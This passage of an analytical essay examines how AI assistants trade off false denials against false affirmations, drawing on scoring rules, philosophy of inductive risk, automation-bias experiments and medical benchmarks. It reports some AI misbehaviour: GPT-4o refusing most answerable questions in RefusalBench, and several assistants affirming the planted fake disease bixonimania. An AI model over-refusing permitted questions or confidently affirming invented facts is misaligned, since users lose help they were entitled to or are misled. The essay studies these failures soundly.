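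Elkan recommended estimating probabilities first and then applying the costs, rather than changing the mix of training examples to shift the classifier's decisions. The estimates must reflect the base rate where the model is used. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 90% probability that something is real, in a test where half the things are real. If only 5% are real in ordinary use, the same evidence supports a probability of 32%. A 90% threshold for saying yes stays the same, but the evidence no longer meets it.

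### One penalty for every wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler scoring rule for testing language models. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − (1 − q)L, which exceeds the 0 for abstaining when q > L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 therefore gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

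We can compare this with the two-threshold rule by measuring costs relative to a correct answer. Abstaining loses 1 point, so c is 1. A wrong answer loses that point plus a penalty of L, so A and D are both 1 + L. If L is 9, the rule is to deny below 10% and affirm above 90%. Because A and D are always equal, no value of L makes missing a real interaction count as worse than inventing one.

Separate penalties for false affirmations and false denials can set the two thresholds independently. Suppose a false affirmation loses 3 points and a false denial loses 9. Adding the point that a correct answer would have earned makes A 4 and D 10, so the threshold is 75% for affirming and 10% for denying. Leaving out that point would give 67% and 11%.

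A single penalty also has to be fairly large before it affects existence questions. Jiang (2026) shows in *Answer or Abstain* that the rule is a version of Chow's. With two possible answers, abstaining gains nothing until the threshold passes 50%, which requires a penalty L above 1, because either "yes" or "no" always has at least an even chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues discuss a recent "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This score never rewards a model for abstaining on whether two drugs interact, though it does reward abstaining when the model's best guess at a birthday has a 5% chance of being right.

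Another approach is to limit the share of answers that are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much abstention this requires. On one set of factual questions, five small open models got an average of 80.4% wrong. To keep wrong answers to 10% of the answers it gives, a model with that error rate would have to abstain on at least 78.2% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 196 right, and even if it gave all of those answers, it could give only about 22 wrong ones within the limit. A limit on total errors has the same weakness as a single penalty, because it counts false denials and false affirmations alike.

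### Who sets the costs

These formulas don't determine what D, A and c should be. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. That ranking allows very different behaviour. If both errors cost 10, abstention costs of 1, 4 and 6 all fit the ranking, but a cost of 1 gives thresholds of 10% and 90%, a cost of 4 gives 40% and 60%, and a cost of 6 means the assistant should never abstain on a yes-or-no question.

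Asking experts does not easily settle where a threshold should be. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis has to be before a doctor should treat it without further testing. Most physicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. A threshold of 50% implies that treating someone who doesn't have the disease is as bad as leaving someone who has it untreated, while 2.5% implies that leaving the patient untreated is 39 times as bad.

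One explanation in the review is that clinicians mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death caused by withholding it. Developers might have a similar bias if an invented drug interaction embarrasses them more than a missed one. They would then set A too high relative to D.

Philosophers of science call the general problem inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that this risk brings ethics into science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

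Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, credits several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s with seeing that values could not be kept out of science completely. In 2000 she extended the argument to earlier steps in research, such as classifying ambiguous evidence. An assistant faces similar choices before it reaches a verdict. For example, if it counts interactions that researchers have seen only in the laboratory, it will make fewer false denials but more false affirmations.

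The argument applies to an assistant's developers even if they never discuss costs. A developer who trains a model to maximise accuracy gives no credit for either an abstention or a wrong answer. This sets c, A and D equal, so the model scores best by always answering. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore their value judgments still make them, only haphazardly, and the same applies to developers who ignore these costs.

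### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and argued that they should only assign probabilities to them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same probability that the batch is safe might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so there is no single cost of being wrong about the vaccine. The person who knows how the vaccine will be used should make the decision.

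For an assistant, this would mean replying "there is about a 4% chance that these drugs interact" and leaving the decision to the user. There is a strong case for this when the assistant knows little about the situation. One study in the tuberculosis review inferred doctors' thresholds from their decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For hospital patients who might have tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold was 3.4% if they were unstable and about 80% if they were stable. A user who asks an assistant about tuberculosis may not mention whether the patient is stable.

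Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 4%, and so still has to judge whether the evidence for it is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That answer helps less once an adviser has to put the belief into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, partly by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. An assistant that must choose between "unlikely" and "possible" for a 4% chance has to consider what the user will do with each word.

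Jeffrey's proposal also needs probabilities that the user can trust. Kotte found that the average confidence of six open models ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on one task to 80% on another. Suppose an assistant reports a 95% chance that each of several things exists, but only 70% of them do. A user who loses 10 by believing in something that doesn't exist, and 1 by checking, would skip the check because the expected loss from believing appears to be 0.5, when it is actually 3. Kalai and colleagues add that users rarely state a confidence threshold and that some disregard low-confidence warnings.

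Even an assistant with perfect probabilities would sometimes need a threshold. A user who asks which drugs to avoid with a new prescription wants a short list, not a probability for each of a thousand drugs. The assistant has to leave most of them out, and each omission may be an implied denial. An assistant that drafts a legal brief also has to either cite a case or leave it out. In these situations, the developer or the organisation that deploys the assistant will usually have to set the costs of each kind of error before the user sees anything.

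Reporting probabilities works best for a single question from someone who understands the number and knows how bad a mistake would be. For other users, an assistant could base its reply on a cautious default and include the probability. A vet vaccinating a monkey could then use that probability to reach a different decision from a parent.

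## How each error is caught and what users do after it

The costs of a false denial (D) and a false affirmation (A) both shrink if the user notices the mistake before acting on it. The chance of that depends on how much work it takes to check the answer and whether the user bothers to check.

### The work of checking

When an assistant invents a court case, it usually supplies a name, a year and a page number. A user can look up the page in a minute and find a different case or none. If the assistant instead wrongly says that no court has ruled on a point, the user has to search for a ruling without knowing its name or date, and can't tell whether another hour of searching would find it.

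Users also discover false affirmations by accident. If an assistant tells a user that a made-up paper exists, the user will probably want to read it and will discover the error when trying to download it, but a user who is told that a real paper doesn't exist has little reason to keep looking.

In strict logic, a false denial is easier to disprove than a false affirmation, because a single genuine find refutes a denial, whereas a failed search never quite proves that something doesn't exist. An invented legal case is easy to expose only because it has a precise citation and the user can search a database that should hold every case with such a citation. Many other false affirmations are harder to check. If an assistant says that two drugs interact when they don't, a user who finds no entry in a reference work may still wonder whether anyone has studied the pair.

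Whether a user catches an error also depends on what they already know. A researcher can reject the claim that her own paper doesn't exist without searching, and a patient who once reacted badly to two drugs may immediately spot a false denial of the risk. An invented court case can be much harder to catch if other web pages repeat it, because a search then returns several apparent confirmations, and only the court's own records will show that the case never existed. Searching the web once is then worse than not searching, because it leaves the user more confident that the case is real.

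### What an empty search shows

Suppose users ask about 1,000 things, of which 300 exist, and search for each one with a tool that finds half of the real ones. The tool finds 150 and misses 150. It also finds nothing for the 700 things that don't exist, so 850 searches come back empty. In 150 of those 850 cases, or 17.6%, the thing is real.

In general, if b is the base rate and r is the recall of the search, the chance that the thing exists after an empty search is:

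b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + 1 − b)

| Base rate | Recall 50% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 53.8% | 18.9% | 2.3% |

The formula also gives the recall that a denial requires. With a base rate of 30%, an assistant with a deny threshold of 10% needs a search with a recall of about 74% before an empty result justifies a "no". If a false denial is serious enough to put the threshold at 1%, the search needs a recall of about 97.7%, which is hard to achieve with a literature search tool, for example.

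The formula assumes that the search returns no false finds, but copied inventions can cause them. If the tool in the example wrongly returned something for 10% of the things that don't exist, there would be 630 empty results for them instead of 700, and the chance that something exists after an empty search would rise only slightly, to 19.2%. The effect on positive results would be larger, because the tool would produce 70 false finds alongside 150 real ones, making almost a third of its finds wrong.

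The value of r should be the tool's recall for things like the one in question, because a tool that finds nearly every famous case may miss most obscure ones. If the user is searching because an assistant has already said "no", b should be the probability after that answer, not before it.

Repeating an empty search can add little evidence if both searches use the same index. Each empty search with recall r multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − r, but only if the searches are independent. Two independent empty searches with 50% recall would lower a 30% chance that it exists to 9.7%. If they share an index, the second may miss everything the first missed, and the chance stays at the 17.6% left by the first search. This is roughly the situation when an assistant and a user rely on the same search engine.

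### When a missing record means "no"

If recall is 100%, the formula gives zero, and anything the search doesn't find doesn't exist. This is the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised in 1978. The programming language Prolog has a related rule, negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program fails to derive it from its facts and rules.

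The assumption suits a company's list of its own employees because the company decides who is on it. It doesn't suit a list of drug interactions, because drugs can interact without anyone having recorded it. A database can also be complete in only some respects. A pharmacy's records, for example, may include every medicine it has dispensed to a patient but not the ones the patient bought elsewhere. Database designers can mark which parts are complete, so that a system answers "no" when something is missing from those parts and "unknown" when it is missing from the rest.

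Even a complete record gives a misleading empty result if the user misspells a name or uses a different term. A search's recall is therefore the share of real things on record multiplied by the share of those that the query retrieves. If a database holds 99% of the relevant cases and the user's query would retrieve 85% of them, recall is about 84%. If 30% of the cases users search for exist, an empty result still leaves a 6.4% chance that the case exists.

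### Whether models notice what is missing

An implied denial gives the user nothing to look up, so one option is to ask a model whether anything is missing from the answer. Models have been much worse at finding omissions than at spotting something that shouldn't be there.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of the task. It gave models a complete document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list the missing items. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The score was F1, which falls when a model overlooks a deletion or lists something that is still there.

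The best of the 14 models at finding deletions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%. To test whether the models had trouble with deletions or with comparing two documents, Fu and colleagues had three of them find inserted lines instead. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. They scored an average of 56.9% lower on deletions.

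The proposed explanation is that a model works by relating pieces of text to one another, and a deletion leaves no text to relate to. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which is consistent with this explanation, although a placeholder would make the task easier for almost any reader.

Newer models were still worse at detecting deletions than insertions. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave similar tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, mainly to study the effect of stray spaces inside words. All three were close to perfect at finding insertions in code, but the paper describes the detection of deletions as "far from ceiling". An assistant that can run code could avoid the problem by using an ordinary file-comparison program, but only if it has the complete document.

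Most real checks have no complete version to compare with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of notes that AI scribes draft from recordings of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact removed, added or altered. A language model judge read the transcript and scored each note. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower than its twin 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

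Asking the judge explicitly to look for missing facts mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. Two versions that gave a yes-or-no verdict flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. One prompt that used this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. According to a companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), the same prompt caught 58.9% of the omissions graded as critical.

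The judges in the main comparison could not reason before answering, which may have hurt their performance. Two of the versions also showed the gap when Fox and colleagues reran them on a Gemini model that could. The listing procedure also needs a source that contains all the facts. A transcript does, but no document contains every interaction of a new drug, so a model checking a list of interactions has to identify any missing ones on its own.

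*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review answer keys, which they could change by deleting or adding entries. Some keys had two wrong entries added, and others had two correct entries removed. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored 37.5% but also added an average of 5.5 entries to each key that was already correct. A model that reviewed a list of drug interactions this way would correct some of the false denials implied by missing entries but introduce more false affirmations.

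An assistant that searches before it answers also has to notice when its search results lack the fact it needs. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered documents so that they no longer supported an answer, for example by removing a key fact. A model got credit for declining only if it also identified the defect. The best model did so 73.0% of the time when given one document. With several documents, the best score was only 47.4%. GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable single-document questions.

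### Experiments on people who rely on automated advice

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists divide its effects into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong alert. A false or implied denial leads to an omission error, and a false affirmation leads to a commission error.

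Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds of error in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of study to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. The students worked with no alerts for three patients, correct alerts for three, and incorrect alerts for three. The incorrect system gave no alert for the unsafe drug and a false alert for a safe one.

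| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student missed the unsafe drug** | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Student withheld the safe drug** | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

A missing alert did more damage than having no alert system. Students caught about half of the unsafe drugs when they knew nothing was checking their work, but fewer than a quarter when they believed a system was checking and it failed to alert them. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always consult the built-in drug reference.

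Which error misled the students more depends on the baseline. Compared with no alerts, the false alert added 57 percentage points to commission errors, about twice the 29 points that the missing alert added to omission errors. But the thresholds for denying and affirming use costs measured relative to a correct answer. Measured that way, the missing alert added 70 points and the false alert 59. Because these effects are similar, the ratio of D to A would depend mainly on how much each mistake harms the patient.

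The participants were students and the patients were imaginary, so the rates may be quite different among doctors treating real patients. Each incorrect scenario also combined a missing alert with a false one, and the false alert may have drawn attention away from the unsafe drug. The experiment didn't cover long-term effects, such as clinicians tiring of false alarms.

Experienced radiologists also made both errors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once alone and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong. For four patients with lung cancer, the "AI" result was "normal", and the radiologists' rate of missed cases rose from 2.7% when they read alone to between 20.7%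 and 33.0%. For eight healthy patients, the result was "abnormal", and the rate of unnecessary follow-up scans rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

These figures come from only five radiologists and a handful of X-rays, so their exact sizes mean little. Still, misses varied between sessions and were lowest when the system drew a box around each suspicious area. The system drew no box on the four cancers it missed, so the boxes can't have directly helped radiologists find them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving the radiologists more attention for images the system had passed as normal.

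Other studies of medical images differ on how far experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but had no effect on that share among very experienced readers. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment in which experience helped less. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

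People don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers who reviewed an initial opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

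Abstention may reduce one kind of error but not the other. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians working alone, with an AI's predictions, and with an AI that withheld some predictions. The AI's predictions raised the rate of unnecessary treatment from 40% to 55% and the rate of missed treatment from 31% to 41%. When the AI abstained on some cases, unnecessary treatment returned to about its original level, but missed treatment remained high, at 42%. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a reason not to treat, which would make abstaining harmful when the patient has the condition. The increase in missed treatment appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI.

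Trials with recent AI systems show over-reliance in some settings and very little in others. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias even when a language model's advice was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's outputs on 122 low-confidence questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams with the right answer abandoned it because of an AI's advice only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. These teams had guessed before taking the AI's advice, which probably protected them. When several AIs gave the same wrong answer, the teams abandoned a correct guess more than 10% of the time, so asking a second assistant is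 a poor check if both make the same mistake.

These two question-answering studies classify advice as right or wrong and don't separate denials from affirmations. The prescribing and radiology experiments are better evidence for comparing the two, although their systems were simulated and gave alerts or labels instead of written answers.

### How detection changes the expected cost

An error that the user catches in time costs only the time spent checking. If H is the harm from an uncaught error, q is the chance of catching it and k is the cost of the check, the expected cost of the error is:

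qk + (1 − q)H

When setting the thresholds, A and D should be the expected harm from a false affirmation and a false denial, after accounting for how often users catch each error and the effort that takes. Suppose an uncaught invented reference does 100 units of harm, but users catch 95% of them with a look-up whose effort counts as 1 unit. A is then about 6. If an uncaught missed reference does only 20 units of harm, but users catch just 10% of them, with searches that count as 5 units, D is 18.5. D is about three times A, even though a missed reference does a fifth as much harm when uncaught.

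If abstaining has a loss of 1, the assistant should say yes when the probability is above 83% and no when it is below 5.4%. If users never caught either error, the thresholds would be 99% and 5%. Detection greatly lowers the threshold for yes but barely changes the threshold for no, because users catch so few of the false denials.

The result depends heavily on q, the chance that the user checks multiplied by the chance that the check exposes the error. If users caught only 40% of the invented references, A would be about 60 and the affirm threshold would go back up to 98%. A developer who assumes users look up every reference will therefore set the threshold too low. The students in the prescribing experiment could open a drug reference from the same screen, yet they avoided the mistake after only 36% of the false alerts and 22% of the missing ones.

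Difficult checks probably lower q because they fail more often and fewer people attempt them. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. An assistant can make checking easier by linking to the original record when it says yes. When it says no, it can name the sources and search terms it used, so a user who doubts the answer can look elsewhere.

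## Medicine: missed interactions and invented conditions

### Opposite errors on the same patients

Dentists often have only a few minutes to check a new prescription against everything a patient already takes. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (2025) tested whether five AI models could make this check for 500 simulated patients having a lower wisdom tooth removed. Each patient received a painkiller, an antibiotic and a short course of steroids, on top of long-term medicines such as blood thinners, antidepressants or diabetes drugs. The models gave each case one of five grades: no interaction, no action needed, monitor the patient, consider changing the treatment, or avoid the combination. The last two grades counted as "action required".

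Three oral surgeons, each with more than ten years in practice, supplied the reference answers. They graded all 500 cases separately, without seeing the models' answers, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They could consult three standard interaction databases and used the most serious rating when the databases disagreed. The published percentages imply that 50 cases required action.

| | Recall | Specificity | Missed (of 50) | False alarms (of 450) | Accuracy |
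|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-Chat** | 18% | 100% | 41 | 0 | 91.8% |
| **ChatGPT-5** | 98.0% | 56.7% | 1 | 195 | 60.8% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 100% | 42% | 0 | 261 | 47.8% |

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were closer to ChatGPT-5, with recall of 94% and 88% and specificity of about 55%. DeepSeek-Chat had the highest accuracy even though it missed the most interactions. A program that answered "no action" every time would have been 90% accurate.

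At least 18 of DeepSeek-Chat's 41 misses were only one grade too low, since no model was two or more grades off in more than 23 cases. In those cases DeepSeek-Chat recognised an interaction but denied that anyone had to act on it, advising only monitoring when the surgeons wanted to consider a change of treatment.

The models differed less in how well they ranked cases by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.70 and ChatGPT-5 scored 0.78. Much of the difference in their errors therefore came from the risk threshold at which each model called for action.

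The study has several limitations. The patients were simulated and all had the same operation, and each model was tested on each case once. Surgeons, not pharmacists, set the reference answers. Only 50 cases required action, so ChatGPT-5's single miss is compatible with a true recall as low as 89%. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### When the extra false alarms are worth it

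Which model is better depends on the base rate, b, and on the costs of a false denial (D) and a false affirmation (A). The expected cost per question is:

b × (1 − recall) × D + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) × A

At the study's base rate of 10%, the expected harm is 0.082D for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.002D + 0.39A for ChatGPT-5, where D is the harm from a missed interaction and A is the harm from a false alarm. ChatGPT-5 is better if a missed interaction is more than about 4.9 times as harmful as a false alarm.

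At a base rate of 1%, there are far fewer interactions to catch and slightly more chances to raise a false alarm. A miss would then have to be about 54 times as bad as a false alarm for ChatGPT-5 to be the better choice. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the two models are equally good choices at a base rate of about 2.6%. A hospital could reasonably prefer ChatGPT-5 for older patients who take ten drugs and DeepSeek-Chat for healthy people who take two.

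This comparison assumes that every interaction is equally harmful, that users act on every answer, and that recall and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. The last assumption may not hold if the rarer interactions are also more obscure.

### Other models and curated sources

Other studies also found many false alarms. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on the medication lists of 101 intensive care patients. The researchers told it to report only major or contraindicated interactions, then compared its alerts with UpToDate, a database that many hospitals use. Of the model's 726 alerts, only 80, or 11%, were for interactions that UpToDate also lists as serious enough to change or avoid the treatment. Another 297 were for milder interactions, and 349 were for drug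 pairs with no listed interaction.

Despite its many alerts, ChatGPT-5 missed 25 of the interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment, and flagged 59.

The paper's headline sensitivity of 69.8% and specificity of 52.4% measure how well ChatGPT-5 separated "change the treatment" from "avoid the combination" in patients who had a serious interaction, not how well it detected interactions. The patient-level figures are also inconsistent. The median patient had no interactions according to UpToDate, yet 84 of the 101 patients supposedly had at least one serious interaction. The counts of individual alerts are more informative.

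Smaller and older models missed more interactions. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 750 test scenarios, which three clinical pharmacists checked. In the hardest third, the model had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B found the pair 69% to 80% of the time and missed roughly a quarter of the pairs that patients should never take together. Because the models had to name a pair, each wrong choice combined both errors by naming two drugs that don't interact and leaving out the two that do.

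Searching curated medical sources seems to help AI assistants identify drug interactions more than it helps them judge how serious those interactions are. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026) compared ClinicalKey AI, which answers from Elsevier's medical library, with the LexiDrug database on 280 drug pairs known to interact. The two agreed on the type of mechanism more than 99% of the time. But ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding the combination for 174 pairs, compared with 110 for LexiDrug, and advised modifying the treatment for 32, compared with 108. It also rated the evidence as "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% for LexiDrug. Because every pair interacted, the comparison can't show how often ClinicalKey AI would report an interaction that doesn't exist.

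*Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Ajeet Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specialised model called Katana AI flagged 125 interactions among the drugs of 39 patients. Of these, 117, or 93.6%, were correct according to the British National Formulary. Pharmacists scored 85.9%, and ChatGPT scored much lower. The 93.6% is the share of Katana AI's alerts that were right, so it doesn't measure how many interactions the model missed, and a tool could achieve the same figure by flagging only the obvious ones.

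The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that language models do well on common drug interactions but fail on rare ones and on guidelines published after their training ended. A test made up of common interactions will therefore overstate how many rare ones the models catch, and these are the hardest to check elsewhere.

### The case against warning about everything

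A missed interaction can kill, but warning about every possible interaction is also risky, because people stop reading warnings when most of them don't matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. According to the ClinicalKey AI study, clinicians override up to 90% of interaction alerts, even those rated as severe.

The oral-surgery figures show how alert fatigue could cancel out the benefit of high recall. ChatGPT-5 flagged 49 of the 50 cases that needed action, along with 195 that didn't. If clinicians ignored 90% of its alerts at random, they would act on about 5 of the 49. DeepSeek-Chat flagged only 9 cases, all correctly, and a clinician who learned this might act on every one. DeepSeek-Chat would then protect more patients, despite missing 82% of the interactions. The two models would protect the same number if clinicians heeded about 18% of ChatGPT-5's alerts.

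Clinicians don't override alerts at random. Four in five of ChatGPT-5's alerts were false alarms, so a clinician who could identify them would be right to override 80% of the alerts. A high override rate is harmful only to the extent that clinicians override real warnings along with the false ones, and the 90% figure alone doesn't show how often that happens.

Following a warning can also do harm. Some cancer drugs, such as erlotinib and dasatinib, need stomach acid to be absorbed, and common acid-reducing medicines can cut the amount that reaches the blood by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often advised against combining them, while LexiDrug more often recommended modifying the treatment. The interaction is real, but a patient who follows ClinicalKey AI's advice may go without relief from painful reflux or switch to a less effective cancer drug.

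The cost of a false affirmation, A, therefore varies from one alarm to the next. It includes the treatment that the patient gives up and the real warnings that a tired clinician will later dismiss. A developer who counts only the minute spent reading the alert will set A too low.

### "No known interaction" and "no data"

LexiDrug, like the Liverpool checker for HIV medicines, has a separate grade for drug pairs with no known interaction. Blotske and colleagues used this grade to select harmless pairs for their tests.

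The right answer about a drug pair can depend on whether editors have cleared it or never reviewed it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 5% of drug pairs interact and that editors recognise 95% of the interactions among the pairs they review. The chance of an interaction is then about 0.3% for a pair they have cleared and still 5% for one they have never reviewed. An assistant with a deny threshold of 1% should deny an interaction in the first case and abstain in the second.

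Researchers often drop this distinction when they build tests. The oral-surgery study graded a combination "no interaction" when the databases reported nothing for it. Ceylan and colleagues likewise compared ChatGPT-5's alerts with pairs that UpToDate listed as "None", though they noted that such a database can miss combinations outside its scope. Some of the 349 alerts for unlisted pairs may therefore have been correct, although it's unlikely that most were.

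Older reference lists can also contain plain mistakes. Blotske and colleagues point out that DDI-Corpus, a widely used collection of more than 5,000 interactions, lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated. Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin, so a patient who took both would double their dose of a blood thinner. A model trained or tested on that entry would get credit for wrongly denying a dangerous interaction.

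Conventional software finds every interaction in its own database when someone enters the right drugs. An assistant that queries such a database can do the same, and has to rely on its own knowledge only for pairs the database doesn't list. It should tell the user whether its answer came from the database or from its own knowledge.

### Omissions in treatment plans

Most medical questions are broader than whether two drugs interact. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Panels of three physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Their 12,747 ratings covered the harm of both taking a wrong action and leaving out a right one. The newest version of the benchmark (2026) adds ten variants of each case, for a total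 of 1,100 tasks.

Omissions account for more than 80% of the severe errors in the newest version. In the first version the share was 76.6%, but a program that chose actions at random also made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. So much of the imbalance comes from the cases, which offer more opportunities to leave out something vital than to recommend something dangerous. Omissions still made up a larger share of the models' severe errors than chance would explain, especially for the weaker models.

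Wu and colleagues also examined whether cautious models were safer. The first version measured restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint. Models that recommended too freely caused harm through unnecessary treatment, and those that recommended too little omitted necessary care. When the researchers prompted GPT-5, a restrained model, to recommend more, its safety improved. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, a less restrained model, less safe.

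The researchers also scored a program that offered only reassurance. It made at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, compared with 9% for the best model and 22% for the worst. Gringras argues in *IatroBench* that major safety benchmarks would not detect this kind of failure because they measure harmful advice and treat its absence as safety.

An omission in NOHARM does not always imply a denial, though. If a model's plan for a rash leaves out a blood test, the doctor may have already ordered the test, or may have wanted only the first step. NOHARM scores the missing test the same whether or not the model presents its plan as complete.

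Errors of omission and commission also don't correspond exactly to false denials and false affirmations. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The weaker of two sample answers recommends giving the next infusion with extra precautions. This is an error of commission based on a false denial, because the answer treats the drug as safe enough to repeat. Conversely, a model that omits a vital drug because it wrongly identifies a contraindication makes an error of omission based on a false affirmation.

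The newest version includes a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. AI assistance reduced harm. The researchers also calculated that if the physicians had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone. This implies that the physicians had thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 had left out. On the benchmark, systems that search clinical sources did better than general-purpose models.

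These results are better evidence about incomplete advice than about questions of whether something exists. The cases came from outpatients at one academic centre, and the experts judged what counted as harm. The rates describe performance on selected difficult cases, not how often patients are harmed in practice.

### An invented disease

AI assistants' answers about bixonimania are a clear case of false affirmation in medicine. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the condition in early 2024. It supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who look at screens too much. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team planted two blog posts about it, as well as two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies that have not been peer reviewed.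 In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

The team had made the fraud easy to spot. One of the papers, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up" three times and lists a "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" among its funders. It reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. However, its abstract has fewer clues and presents bixonimania as a newly identified condition. A system that read only the abstract would have missed the most obvious clues.

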